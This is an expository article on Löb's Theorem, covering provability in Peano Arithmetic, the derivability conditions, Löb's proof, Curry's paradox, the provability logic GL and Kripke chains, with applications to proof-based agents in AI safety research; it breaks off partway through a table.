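# Löb's Theorem and the agent that obeys proofs about its own actions

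## Proofs, programs and sentences about themselves

Löb's Theorem is a result in mathematical logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Martin Löb published it in 1955, answering a question Leon Henkin had posed three years earlier. Researchers in decision theory and AI safety later took it up because it bears on programs that reason about themselves. If an agent is programmed to take an action whenever it finds a proof that it will take that action, the theorem guarantees that such a proof exists, however good or bad the action is. Patrick LaVictoire wrote a primer on the theorem for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. In MIRI's *New report* (2015), he briefly explains that the theorem is important because it shows the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world.

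To judge whether a particular agent has this weakness, a reader needs to know what a proof is, how arithmetic can describe proofs, and how to express a claim about a program's output as a statement that can be proved.

### Formal systems and Peano Arithmetic

A formal system has a precise language, a set of axioms, and rules of inference that produce new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The last line is the sentence that the list proves. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains, a mechanical procedure must be able to recognise the axioms and rules, so checking a proof takes no insight. Oberhoff (2024), in *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?*, writes the whole checker in a few lines of pseudocode. It accepts a list if every line is an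 axiom or a consequence of earlier lines and the last line is the sentence in question. Otherwise it rejects the list.

Finding a proof is harder than checking one, but a crude method is to generate every finite text in order of length and run the checker on each. This search eventually finds a proof of the sentence if one exists, and otherwise never stops.

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal system for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has a symbol for zero, a symbol S for "the next number" (so that SS0 is 2), addition, multiplication, equality and the usual logical symbols. A few axioms define how these behave, such as x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y). PA proves 1 + 1 = 2 from these two axioms. S0 + S0 equals S(S0 + 0) by the second, and S0 + 0 equals S0 by the first, so the sum is SS0. PA also has the principle of induction, by which every number has a property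 if 0 has it and if Sn has it whenever n does. There is one induction axiom for each formula, so there are infinitely many, but a program can still check whether a given sentence is one of them.

The notation P → Q means "if P, then Q" in a weak sense. It is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. The notation ⊢ P means that PA in fact proves P.

### How arithmetic can describe proofs

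PA's language has words for numbers and none for proofs. Kurt Gödel got round this in 1931 by turning texts into numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* works through a small case. Give the symbol "0" the number 1 and the symbol "=" the number 5, so that the expression "0 = 0" becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. Now use these as exponents on the first three primes:

2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430.

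Every number factors into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the expression from 2430. Oberhoff regards the primes as a historical detour, because a computer already treats every text as a number, much as in ASCII, and one can read a string of symbols as a numeral in a large enough base. Either encoding works for what follows, which requires only a mechanical procedure for converting text to numbers and back, for whole proofs as well as single sentences.

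Checking a proof is now a calculation on numbers, and PA can express it. The formula Prf(x, y) holds when x is the code of a proof of the sentence with code y. For any two particular numbers, PA proves the formula if the first codes such a proof and refutes it otherwise. The provability sentence for P, written □P, is "there is an x such that Prf(x, p)", where p is the code of P. This arithmetical sentence is true exactly when PA has a proof of P.

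The box notation is convenient but slightly misleading. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the online course *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, points out that □P contains only the code number of P, not P itself. □P is an arithmetical statement that a number of a certain kind exists, like the statement that there is a prime above one million.

Newcomers tend to confuse P, ⊢ P and □P. Let P be the sentence that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. P is about numbers, and its truth doesn't depend on what anyone can prove. ⊢ P is a statement about PA, made from outside it, and it could be false even if P is true, since a true sentence need not have a proof in PA. □P is the arithmetical counterpart of ⊢ P. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, stresses the practical difference that □P can appear in PA's own proofs, either as a hypothesis ("suppose P is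 provable; then ...") or under another box, even when nobody knows whether P has a proof.

### The derivability conditions

Three facts about the box cover nearly everything the later arguments use. Löb stated them in this form, simplifying a list David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had published in 1939.

- **D1.** If ⊢ P, then ⊢ □P.
- **D2.** ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- **D3.** ⊢ □P → □□P.

D1 means that if PA proves a sentence P, it also proves that P is provable. The proof of P has some code number n. PA can prove by direct calculation that n codes a proof of P, and therefore that such a number exists.

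According to D2, if P → Q and P are both provable, then so is Q. Joining a proof of P → Q to a proof of P and adding Q as the last line gives a proof of Q, and PA can carry out this reasoning about the code numbers.

D3 is the counterpart of D1 inside PA: PA proves that if P is provable, then it is provable that P is provable. Proving D3 requires carrying out the argument for D1 inside PA. *The Unprovability of Consistency* estimates that this would take about a dozen tedious pages and leaves it to the specialist literature.

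The most common manoeuvre is to put a box on both sides of an implication. If ⊢ P → Q, then ⊢ □(P → Q) by D1, and so ⊢ □P → □Q by D2. This works only if PA proves P → Q, not if we have merely assumed it for the sake of argument.

If PA proves P, then by D1 it also proves □P. D1 does not give ⊢ P → □P, which would mean PA proves that if P is true, then P has a proof. That implication is false for some sentences P, as Gödel's second theorem will show.

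Whether the conditions hold also depends on how a formula describes provability, not just on which sentences it picks out. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser devised a variant that counts a proof of P only if no proof of its negation has a smaller code number. If the system is consistent, this variant picks out the same sentences as the ordinary formula. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the system can prove its own "consistency" when this is stated with Rosser's formula, which it cannot do with the ordinary one. Anyone analyzing an agent that searches for proofs therefore has to specify what counts as finding one.

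### Sentences and programs that refer to themselves

The diagonal lemma provides sentences that refer to their own code numbers. For any property of numbers that a formula F(x) expresses, there is a sentence D such that

⊢ D ↔ F(code of D),

where ↔ means that the two sides are both true or both false. Loosely, D attributes the property F to itself.

If n is the code number of a formula with a gap x in it, let d(n) be the code of the sentence formed by putting n into the gap. A program can calculate d, and PA can express anything a program can calculate. Now let B(x) be the formula F(d(x)), let b be its code number, and let D be the sentence F(d(b)), formed by putting b into the gap in B. By the definition of d, d(b) is the code of D. So D holds exactly when F holds of the code of D, and PA can prove this.

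If F is the property of being unprovable, the lemma yields a sentence G with ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G, where ¬ means "not". Gödel used G to show that PA leaves some questions undecided. If F is the property of being provable, the lemma yields a sentence H with ⊢ H ↔ □H, and Henkin asked whether PA proves H. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against taking phrases such as "says of itself" too literally, since the lemma guarantees only that PA proves the two sides equivalent, not that they mean the same. Proofs that use the lemma need only this equivalence.

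Programmers have the same trick. This line of Python prints exactly itself:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The text in quotation marks is a template with a gap marked by %r. The last command fills the gap with the template's own text, just as the lemma puts the code of B into B. (The doubled percent sign makes Python print a single one.) More generally, Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a program can obtain its complete source code and use it in any computation, including one that prints it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses the informal word "quining" for both this and the diagonal lemma. One of the paper's examples is CliqueBot, a player that reads its opponent's source code and cooperates only if it matches CliqueBot's own.

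### An agent's action as an arithmetical sentence

With this in place, a deterministic agent turns into an object of arithmetic. Consider an agent whose whole program is

```
x = 2 + 3
if x > 4: return 5
return 10
```

Call the program A. Its run is a short list of steps, which has a code number just as a proof does. The sentence A = 5 is shorthand for the claim that some number codes a complete run of this program ending in the output 5. Since the program does return 5, PA proves the sentence with a proof that follows the run step by step. By Oberhoff's "Runtime Lemma", whenever a computation ends with a certain output, the theory proves that it has this output and refutes every other. So ⊢ A = 5 and ⊢ ¬(A = 10).

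The agent's situation gets the same treatment. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, discuss an agent that has to choose between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill and cares only about the money. They write the world as a second program, U, which returns 10 if A returns 10 and returns 5 if A returns 5. The sentence U = u states that this program returns the payoff u. From the source code of U alone PA can prove both

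A = 5 → U = 5 and A = 10 → U = 10,

without working out which action the agent takes. This is a different picture from ordinary decision theory, where the world is a function and the agent feeds actions into it from outside. In the arithmetical picture the action is one more fact about a fixed program. The agent returns 5 or it returns 10, and the sentence about the other action is false.

A more elaborate agent might run the proof checker on thousands of candidate proofs, and by quining it might look for proofs about A itself. It is still a deterministic program, and A = 5 is still a claim that a certain number exists. Whether the program halts does matter. If it runs forever, A = 5 is false, but PA may be unable to refute it. Real programs also require untidy bounds on proof length. Barasz and colleagues avoid these by treating their agents as formulas of PA, so that an agent cooperates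 if its formula is true and defects if it is false. They justify this by noting that their tools have equivalents for proofs of bounded length.

### Consistency, soundness and Gödel's second theorem

An agent that acts on proofs needs a proof system that is consistent and, ideally, sound. PA is consistent if it proves no contradiction. A single contradiction would make PA useless to the agent, since in ordinary logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. If ⊥ stands for an absurd sentence such as ¬(0 = 0), PA expresses its own consistency as ¬□⊥. PA is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, because ⊥ is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* assumes that PA is sound, as does nearly all work on these agents.

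Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove ¬□⊥. More generally, no consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The theorem does not cast doubt on PA's consistency or rule out proving it by other means. Barasz and colleagues use PA+1, which is PA with ¬□⊥ as an extra axiom. PA+1 proves the consistency of PA in one line, but it cannot prove its own consistency.

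This supplies the counterexample to ⊢ P → □P, because if PA is consistent, then ¬□⊥ is true but has no proof in PA. It also shows that a consistent system can be unsound. Suppose we add □⊥, the statement that PA is inconsistent, to PA as an axiom. If the new system led to a contradiction, PA could prove ¬□⊥, which Gödel's theorem rules out. So the new system is consistent, even though the added axiom is false.

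The system with the false axiom can make false predictions about programs. Take a program that searches through all PA proofs and returns 5 if it finds a proof of ⊥. It never returns anything, but the system proves that it returns 5. This kind of error cannot occur with a program that halts. If a program returns 10, the system proves that it does not return 5, so a proof that it does would make the system inconsistent. For agents that always halt, consistency is therefore enough to make a proof of A = 5 trustworthy.

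The theorem also implies that PA never proves that a sentence is unprovable in PA. Everything follows from ⊥, so ⊢ ⊥ → P for every P, and boxing both sides gives ⊢ □⊥ → □P. If PA proved ¬□P, it could therefore prove ¬□⊥, which Gödel's theorem rules out. For example, PA proves that the three-line agent above does not return 10, but it cannot prove that "the agent returns 10" is unprovable in PA. PA+1 can prove this. Barasz and colleagues make the same observation about DefectBot, a program that always defects, and call the distinction essential.

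Someone who accepts PA as sound will accept □P → P for every sentence P, meaning that if PA proves P, then P is true. PA itself does not prove all of these implications. When P is ⊥, the implication is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which PA cannot prove. Löb's Theorem covers all the other cases by showing that PA proves □P → P only when it also proves P.

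## What Löb's Theorem says and how to read it

### Henkin's question

In June 1952 the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* printed Henkin's question about H, the sentence that loosely says "I am provable". He asked whether a system such as PA proves H or leaves it undecided.

Gödel's sentence G, which loosely means "I am not provable", is easier to settle. If PA proved G, then G would be false, and a sound system proves nothing false. So PA does not prove G, and G is true. The same reasoning does not settle H. If PA proves H, then H is true, and if PA does not prove H, then H is false. Both outcomes are compatible with PA being sound, so it is hard to see what could decide between them.

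PA can't refute H. If it did, it would also prove ¬□H, and PA never proves that a sentence is unprovable. Halbach and Visser (2014), in *The Henkin Sentence*, think Henkin probably noticed this, since he did not ask whether his sentence was refutable.

Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula one uses to express provability. He accepted any formula that passes a simple test: PA proves the formula of a code number exactly when PA proves the sentence with that code number. Two formulas can pass this test and give opposite answers. Halbach and Visser present simplified examples that Henkin himself suggested. Use self-reference to find a number t that is the code of the sentence

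"t ≠ t, and the sentence with code t is provable".

Call this sentence S, and define a doctored box, □′P, as "the code of P is not t, and □P". For every sentence other than S, the doctored box agrees with the ordinary one. It also correctly excludes S from the provable sentences, because S begins with t ≠ t and PA therefore refutes it. So the doctored box passes Kreisel's test. But □′S is S itself, so S says "I am provable" in the doctored sense, and PA refutes it. If we replace "t ≠ t, and" with "t = t, or" and doctor the box to match, we get a sentence that says "I am provable" and that PA proves at once.

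In a 1954 review, Henkin objected that a formula meaning "provable, or equal to q" expresses a different proposition from "provable", even if the same sentences satisfy both. He wanted to know about the direct formula, "there is a number that codes a proof", and Kreisel's method did not settle that case.

In *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, Löb (1955) showed that PA proves the sentence. He listed conditions that the ordinary provability formula meets, without defining what it is for a formula to express provability, and showed that the answer is the same for every formula that meets them. Later authors trimmed the conditions to D1, D2 and D3. As Halbach and Visser point out, the result is unaffected if some formulas that don't express provability also meet the conditions. The formula x = x meets them, though nobody thinks it expresses provability. The result requires only that every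 formula that does express provability meets the conditions.

Kreisel's refutable example fails D2. PA proves ⊥ → S, since everything follows from ⊥, and so it proves □′(⊥ → S). If D2 held for the doctored box, PA would prove □′⊥ → □′S. PA refutes □′S, so it would also refute □′⊥. The two boxes agree on ⊥, so PA would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. According to *On a Theorem by Bezboruah & Shepherdson* (2026), Kreisel came to believe firmly that a formula for provability must meet conditions of this kind.

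### The theorem in three forms

Löb's first draft dealt only with Henkin's sentence. A footnote in the published paper credits the journal's referee with suggesting a more general statement. Albert Visser later asked Henkin whether he had been the referee, and Henkin confirmed it. The general statement is a rule for getting one theorem from another:

If ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

Henkin's question now has a one-line answer. PA proves H ↔ □H, so it proves □H → H, and by Löb's Theorem it proves H. This doesn't depend on the choice of code numbers or how one constructs H.

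If PA is sound, H is also true. Soundness matters because, as *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (2023) warns, the truth of such a sentence does not follow from its provability alone. The unsound system discussed earlier, PA with the false axiom □⊥ added, is a counterexample. It proves this axiom and, by D1, also proves that the axiom is provable in the system. It therefore proves that the axiom is equivalent to its own provability in the system. So the axiom is a provable Henkin sentence for this system, but it is false.

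The second form of the theorem puts the same fact inside PA:

⊢ □(□P → P) → □P.

The rule applies only when PA proves □P → P. PA proves the internal form for every P, so a PA proof can use that form as a step even when nobody knows whether PA proves □P → P. This matters when one program uses PA to reason about what another program can prove.

Each form can be derived from the other. To derive the rule from the internal form, suppose ⊢ □P → P. Then D1 gives ⊢ □(□P → P), and the internal form gives ⊢ □P. Together with the supposition, this gives ⊢ P.

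Halbach and Visser prove the other direction by applying the rule to the internal form. Let Q be the sentence □(□P → P) → □P. The rule gives Q once PA proves □Q → Q, so it is enough to derive □P inside PA from the assumptions □Q and □(□P → P).

1. D3 turns □(□P → P) into □□(□P → P).
2. By D2, this and □Q give □□P.
3. By D2 again, □□P and □(□P → P) give □P.

So PA proves □Q → Q, and by the rule it proves Q.

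The third form is the contrapositive of the rule: if PA does not prove P, then PA does not prove □P → P. It is logically equivalent to the rule, but it draws attention to a limit on what PA can prove about its own reliability. The rule is the form that matters for agents acting on proofs, because it guarantees that a proof of P exists once PA proves □P → P.

### What PA can prove about its own reliability

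The philosopher Graham Priest explains in Inference (2021) why this limit is surprising. If PA is sound, all the implications □P → P are true, and each seems to be a weak claim. It means only that PA has not proved P by mistake, without implying that P is true or has a proof. Yet PA proves the implication only when it already proves P, in which case the reassurance is unnecessary.

PA proves □(1 + 1 = 2) → 1 + 1 = 2 only because 1 + 1 = 2 is already a theorem, and an implication is true whenever its second half is. The proof doesn't use the first half, so it would work equally well with any other statement there, even a false one such as 0 = 1. It therefore doesn't depend on whether PA's proofs are reliable.

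*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the example of the Riemann Hypothesis (RH), an open conjecture from 1859 about a function connected with the prime numbers. The cautious claim that RH is true if PA proves it is written □RH → RH. If PA proved this claim, then by Löb's Theorem it would also prove RH, so the claim is exactly as hard to prove in PA as RH itself. Critch notes that if RH is false, a PA proof of the claim would mean that PA proves a falsehood.

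PA+1, the system that adds PA's consistency as an axiom, can prove the cautious claim without settling RH. RH is equivalent to the claim that every natural number passes a certain calculable test. If RH is false, some number fails the test, and PA can refute RH by doing the calculation. If PA also proved RH, it would be inconsistent, contrary to the added axiom. Löb's Theorem limits what a system can prove about its own proofs, so it doesn't rule out this argument, which uses PA+1 to reason about proofs in PA. The same limit applies to PA+1 when the box refers to proofs in PA+1.

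If P is a contradiction, then □P → P amounts to ¬□⊥, and the rule becomes Gödel's second theorem, which states that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves a contradiction. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) derives the theorem this way, with 0 = S0 as the contradiction, and *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) points out that a course could therefore teach Löb's Theorem first. Gödel had already remarked in 1933 that no system containing arithmetic proves □P → P for every P, since proving it for a contradiction would amount to proving consistency. Löb showed that PA can't prove □P → P for any P it can't prove, even if P is true. For example, ¬□⊥ is true, but PA can't prove "if PA proves that it is consistent, then it is consistent".

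Priest does not accept the limit as final. He argues that to prove something is to establish it, so the implications □P → P seem true by the meaning of "prove", and one should expect some axiom system for arithmetic to prove them all. Löb's argument would have to fail in such a system, and the step Priest prefers to reject is modus ponens, which infers Q from P and P → Q. Systems of this kind exist. They prove every truth of arithmetic and every implication □P → P, and although they also prove some contradictions, these do not make every statement provable. Whether they prove Henkin's sentence is unknown. Such a system looks unsuitable for an agent that acts on proofs, because the agent would have to live with contradictory theorems and could no longer rely on inferring U = 5 from A = 5 and A = 5 → U = 5.

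In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the limit to an agent that acts only on proofs and is deciding whether to build a successor with the same proof system. The agent can prove that the successor will do only what the successor has proved safe, but it can't conclude in general that those actions will be safe, because that step needs □P → P for sentences P that the agent has not proved.

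### A reasoner who believes in her own beliefs

Raymond Smullyan's "Logicians Who Reason About Themselves" (1986) recasts the theorem in terms of belief, reading □P as "the reasoner believes P". In this version, a reasoner who believes "if I come to believe P, then P will be true" will come to believe P. For example, a patient who is convinced that a treatment will work if she believes it will, and who is the kind of reasoner Smullyan describes, will eventually believe that it will work. Smullyan calls a reasoner modest if she believes "if I believe P, then P" only for P that she already believes. All reasoners of the relevant kind are modest, which is the contrapositive form of the theorem again.

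The relevant kind of reasoner must meet several strong assumptions, which *Forever Undecided*, Smullyan's book of puzzles on the subject, introduces one at a time. She sooner or later believes every logical consequence of what she believes. If she believes something, she also believes that she believes it. For the theorem, she must also believe that she has these habits. Together these assumptions play the same role as D1, D2 and D3.

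The patient also needs a substitute for the diagonal lemma, and Smullyan gets it from an island where knights make only true statements and knaves make only false ones. Suppose an islander tells her, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, the treatment will work." Let K be the sentence that this islander is a knight, and P the sentence that the treatment will work. If the patient accepts the rules of the island, she believes that K is true exactly when the islander's statement is true, so she believes K ↔ (□K → P). K now refers to her own belief in K without the use of code numbers.

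Milder forms of self-confidence can also make a reasoner inconsistent. In *Forever Undecided*, a stable reasoner is one who believes P whenever she believes that she believes P. Suppose a stable reasoner of the relevant kind also believes that she is stable. Then for every P she believes □□P → □P. This is Löb's hypothesis with □P in place of P, so she believes □P. Since she is stable, she then believes P, and because P could be anything, she believes everything.

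The comparison with belief is limited because a patient's confidence might help her recover and so make itself true, whereas a PA proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would have no effect on the prime numbers. □P → P normally holds because PA proves only what was already true. An agent that acts on proofs about its own actions is an exception, since finding the proof causes the action. The patient can also accept "if I believe it, it will work" on her doctor's word, but PA can prove □P → P only from its axioms. Adding □P → P to PA as an axiom produces a different system, which need not prove P because the box in the axiom still refers to provability in PA.

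Real believers also do not fully meet Smullyan's assumptions, and they are less than certain of many of their beliefs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle Yudkowsky and Herreshoff met does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities. It adds that Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties over time.

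Nobody can know something false, so logics of knowledge often include the axiom "if the agent knows P, then P". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that Löb's Theorem also holds for knowledge if the logic meets the right conditions. A logic that met those conditions and kept this axiom would prove every sentence. To avoid this, the designer of a logic of knowledge has to give something up, such as the ability to form sentences that refer to the agent's knowledge of those same sentences.

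### Two ways to misread the theorem

It is easy to slide from "if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P" to "if □P → P is true, then P is true". *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* turns this slide into a puzzle. The deduction theorem, a standard result in logic, states that if one can derive F from a hypothesis Q, then one can prove Q → F. Löb's Theorem seems to derive C from the hypothesis □C → C, so it seems that one can prove

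(□C → C) → C

for every sentence C. If C has no proof, □C → C is true because its first half is false, and by the displayed formula C is true too. Everything without a proof would be true. There is no proof that 2 = 1, and therefore 2 = 1.

The mistake is in the use of the deduction theorem. Löb's Theorem requires that PA has proved □C → C, not just that we assume it. The theorem's proof puts a box around consequences of □C → C, which D1 allows when □C → C is a theorem but not when it is only an assumption. The correct internal statement is □(□C → C) → □C, with a box around both the hypothesis and the conclusion. When C is "2 = 1", the implication □C → C is true, because PA is consistent and does not prove C. But PA does not prove this implication, so □(□C → C) is false and nothing follows about C.

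To apply the theorem, one supposes □P and derives P from it within PA. This proves □P → P, and P then follows by the theorem. The supposition is temporary, so the theorem does not permit one to assume that a proof of P exists, though starting with "suppose □P" can make it look that way. For Henkin's sentence H, the derivation takes one step, because PA proves that H and □H are equivalent.

Let P be the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. To prove □P → P, one would start by assuming that some number codes a PA proof of P. Nothing about even numbers follows from this unless one also assumes that PA's proofs can be trusted, which is the implication one is trying to prove. A mathematician may be sure that PA is sound, but the rule requires a proof of the implication in PA. By Löb's Theorem, PA has such a proof only if it can prove P. Assuming □P helps mainly when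 P depends on whether P has a proof. H is like this by construction, and so is the sentence A = a when the agent's program takes action a on finding a proof of that sentence.

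## How to prove the theorem and calculate with it

### Löb's proof

Suppose PA proves □P → P. To show that PA then proves P, take a sentence L that the diagonal lemma supplies, with

⊢ L ↔ (□L → P).

Loosely, L says "if I am provable, then P". The rest of the proof uses only ordinary logic, the premise □P → P and the three derivability conditions. PA proves every line in this table:

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
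|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → P) | Left-to-right half of the equivalence for L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → P)) | D1, applied to line 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → P) | D2, applied to line 2 |
| 4 | □(□L → P) → (□□L → □P) | D2 |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □P) | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □L → □□L | D3 |
| 7 | □L → □P | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □P → P | The premise |
| 9 | □L → P | Lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | L | Line 9 and the right-to-left half of the equivalence |
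| 11 | □L | D1, applied to line 10 |
| 12 | P | Lines 9 and 11 |

Lines 1 to 7 show that a proof of L would yield a proof of P. If L has a proof, then so does □L → P, because PA proves the two equivalent. By D3, □L also has a proof. Combining these proofs gives a proof of P. Lines 1 to 7 don't use the premise, so line 7 holds for every sentence P, including false ones. *Löb's Lemma*, a post on the Alignment Forum, recommends treating these lines as a separate result, which makes the theorem much easier to follow.

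We then use the premise to get from "P is provable" to P, which gives □L → P. PA has already proved that □L → P is equivalent to L, so it proves L. By D1 it also proves □L, and therefore P. Line 11 would fail if we had merely assumed the premise.

L is less mysterious than it looks. If P is true, then so is □L → P, and therefore so is L. PA thus proves P → L, and boxing both sides gives □P → □L, the converse of line 7. So PA proves that L is provable exactly when P is, and we can replace □L with □P in the equivalence for L:

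⊢ L ↔ (□P → P).

The self-referential sentence turns out to be equivalent to the premise of the theorem.

The table assumes D3, the condition that takes many pages of tedious work to prove. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) had a computer check this work too. They used Lean 4, a programming language in which a small checker verifies every step of a proof. They first derived Löb's Theorem and its internal form from the three conditions and a diagonal lemma. Then they constructed an actual provability formula and verified that it meets the conditions. Earlier computer-checked proofs of Gödel's second theorem had either assumed some of the necessary facts or replaced arithmetic with a theory of finite sets. Saitou and Noguchi's base system is also much weaker than PA, because it allows induction only for simple formulas, roughly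 those of the form "a number with some checkable property exists".

### Why Curry's paradox proves too much

If we put "true" in place of "provable" in L, we get a paradox that the logician Haskell Curry published in 1942. Let C be the sentence "if this sentence is true, then P", and let P be "Julius Caesar was a frog", an example from Priest's article in Inference. The argument goes as follows:

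1. Suppose C is true. Then things are as C says: if C is true, then P. Since C is true by supposition, P.
2. So, without the supposition, if C is true, then P.
3. This is what C says, so C is true.
4. By steps 2 and 3, P.

The argument uses no facts about Caesar, so it would prove any sentence. Priest remarks that it would be objectionable even if it proved a true sentence such as "Julius Caesar was Roman", because nobody should be able to establish a historical fact this way.

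Löb's proof has nearly the same structure as Curry's argument, but Curry's argument obtains P itself from the truth of C, while line 7 obtains only the provability of P from the provability of L. Löb's argument can continue only if someone proves the remaining step, □P → P, in PA. Curry's argument needs no separate proof of its corresponding step, because we normally accept that a sentence is true exactly when things are as it says. To show by Löb's route that 0 = 1, one would first need a PA proof of "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which Gödel's second theorem rules out unless PA is inconsistent.

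The usual response to the paradox is to deny that the principle "X is true exactly when X" holds for every sentence X. Alfred Tarski proposed a hierarchy of languages, each of which can express truth only for the languages below it. In arithmetic this restriction is unavoidable. Suppose there were a formula True(x) such that PA proved True(code of X) ↔ X for every X. The diagonal lemma would then give the sentence C, and PA could use Curry's argument to prove everything. So if PA is consistent, no such formula for truth exists, although there is a formula for provability.

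Priest thinks this comparison hides a difference. On the usual view, some instances of the principle about truth are not true, whereas the implications □P → P are all true if PA is sound, even those that PA can't prove.

### A proof from Gödel's second theorem

Löb's Theorem also follows from Gödel's second theorem. To prove the contrapositive, suppose PA does not prove P. We need to show that PA does not prove □P → P either.

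Let PA + ¬P be the system that adds ¬P to PA as an axiom. This system is consistent, because if ¬P led to a contradiction, PA could prove P, and we have supposed that it does not. Now suppose that PA proves □P → P.

1. PA then proves ¬P → ¬□P, which is the same implication turned round.
2. PA + ¬P has ¬P as an axiom, so it proves ¬□P.
3. PA proves that if P is unprovable in PA, then PA + ¬P is consistent. The proof is the argument of the last paragraph, carried out on code numbers.
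4. PA + ¬P therefore proves its own consistency.

By Gödel's second theorem no consistent system of this kind can do that, so PA does not prove □P → P.

The argument applies Gödel's theorem to PA + ¬P. This works because PA with one more axiom still contains enough arithmetic, and a program can still recognise its axioms. Saitou and Noguchi checked a version of the theorem that covers this case. The new axiom may well be false, since P could be a true sentence that PA can't prove, but Gödel's theorem requires the axioms to be consistent, not true.

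The reasoning is not circular, even though Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's Theorem in which P is a contradiction, because the twelve-line proof does not rely on Gödel's theorem. With ⊥ in place of P, the equivalence for L becomes L ↔ ¬□L, so L is Gödel's sentence G. The twelve lines then show that if PA proves ¬□⊥, it proves ⊥. The same lines work for PA + ¬P if the box means provability in that system.

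### The provability logic GL

Both proofs treat □ almost as an algebraic symbol. They never look inside a proof or mention a particular code number. Provability logic makes this way of working systematic. Its standard system is called GL, after Gödel and Löb. A formula of GL consists of letters such as p and q, which stand for arbitrary sentences, together with ⊥, the usual logical symbols and □. GL has these axioms:

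- every formula that is true by propositional logic alone,
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B),
- □(□A → A) → □A.

It has two rules. From A and A → B one may infer B, and from a theorem A one may infer □A.

GL's axioms with boxes are D2 and the internal form of Löb's Theorem, and its rule for adding a box is D1. D3, □A → □□A, is not an axiom because it follows from the rest. Let B be A ∧ □A, where ∧ means "and". Since □B implies □A, GL proves A → (□B → B). D1 and D2 then give □A → □(□B → B). By Löb's axiom, the right-hand side implies □B, which implies □□A.

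If we replace the letters in a theorem of GL with arithmetical sentences and read □ as provability in PA, the result is a theorem of PA. Robert Solovay proved the converse in 1976: if GL does not prove a formula, some replacement of its letters gives a sentence that PA does not prove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, GL captures everything that PA can prove about its own provability formula in the language of GL. A program can decide whether GL proves any given formula, but no program can do the same for PA.

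The result that matters most for agents concerns self-reference. Suppose a sentence p must satisfy

p ↔ F(p),

where F(p) is a formula in which every p is inside a box. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that such an equation always has a solution in which p does not appear. The solution is also unique, in the sense that GL proves any two solutions equivalent. Logicians call this the fixed-point theorem for GL.

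The equation for Gödel's sentence, p ↔ ¬□p, has the solution ¬□⊥, so Gödel's sentence is equivalent in PA to the statement that PA is consistent. The equation for L, p ↔ (□p → q), has the solution □q → q, as we found by hand.

The condition about boxes is needed because p ↔ ¬p has no solution and every sentence solves p ↔ p. Putting the p on the right inside a box prevents both problems.

Barasz and colleagues show that uniqueness carries over to PA. If PA proves that two arithmetical sentences each satisfy the same equation of this kind, it also proves them equivalent. For example, even if two programmers write their agents in different languages and use different code numbers for proofs, PA proves that the agents act alike if it proves the same equation for both agents' actions.

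The theorem extends to several equations at once, which are needed when, for example, two agents search for proofs about each other. *A primer on provability logic* states this version, and a comment below the primer gives a proof.

### Calculating on a Kripke chain

One could solve these equations by manipulating formulas, but there is an easier method. It uses models named after the logician Saul Kripke, in which a formula can be true at some "worlds" and false at others. For the present purpose the worlds can form a simple chain, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The rules are:

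- ⊥ is false at every world.
- "Not", "and", "if" and the other logical symbols work as usual within each world.
- □A is true at world n if A is true at every world with a lower number.

World 0 has no lower worlds, so every formula of the form □A is true there, including □⊥. At every higher world, □⊥ is false, because ⊥ is false at world 0. Similarly, □□⊥ is true at worlds 0 and 1 and false from world 2 on.

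We can allow a world where PA proves a contradiction because PA with the false axiom □⊥ added is consistent. World 0 represents the situation this system describes, and everything PA proves holds there too. World 1 represents a situation in which PA is consistent but proves the false sentence □⊥. The worlds are not moments in time, and an agent does not move from one to the next.

Löb's axiom holds on the chain by an argument that resembles induction. Suppose □(□A → A) is true at world 3, so that □A → A is true at worlds 0, 1 and 2. At world 0, □A is true automatically, so A is true. At world 1, □A is true because A is true at world 0, so A is true at world 1 too. The same step gives A at world 2. A is therefore true at every world below 3, which makes □A true at world 3.

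Now take an equation P ↔ F(P) in which P appears only inside boxes on the right. Whether a boxed formula is true at world n depends only on lower worlds, so the equation determines P at world 0, then at world 1, and so on upwards. The table does this for two equations:

| Equation | Formula | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | All later worlds |
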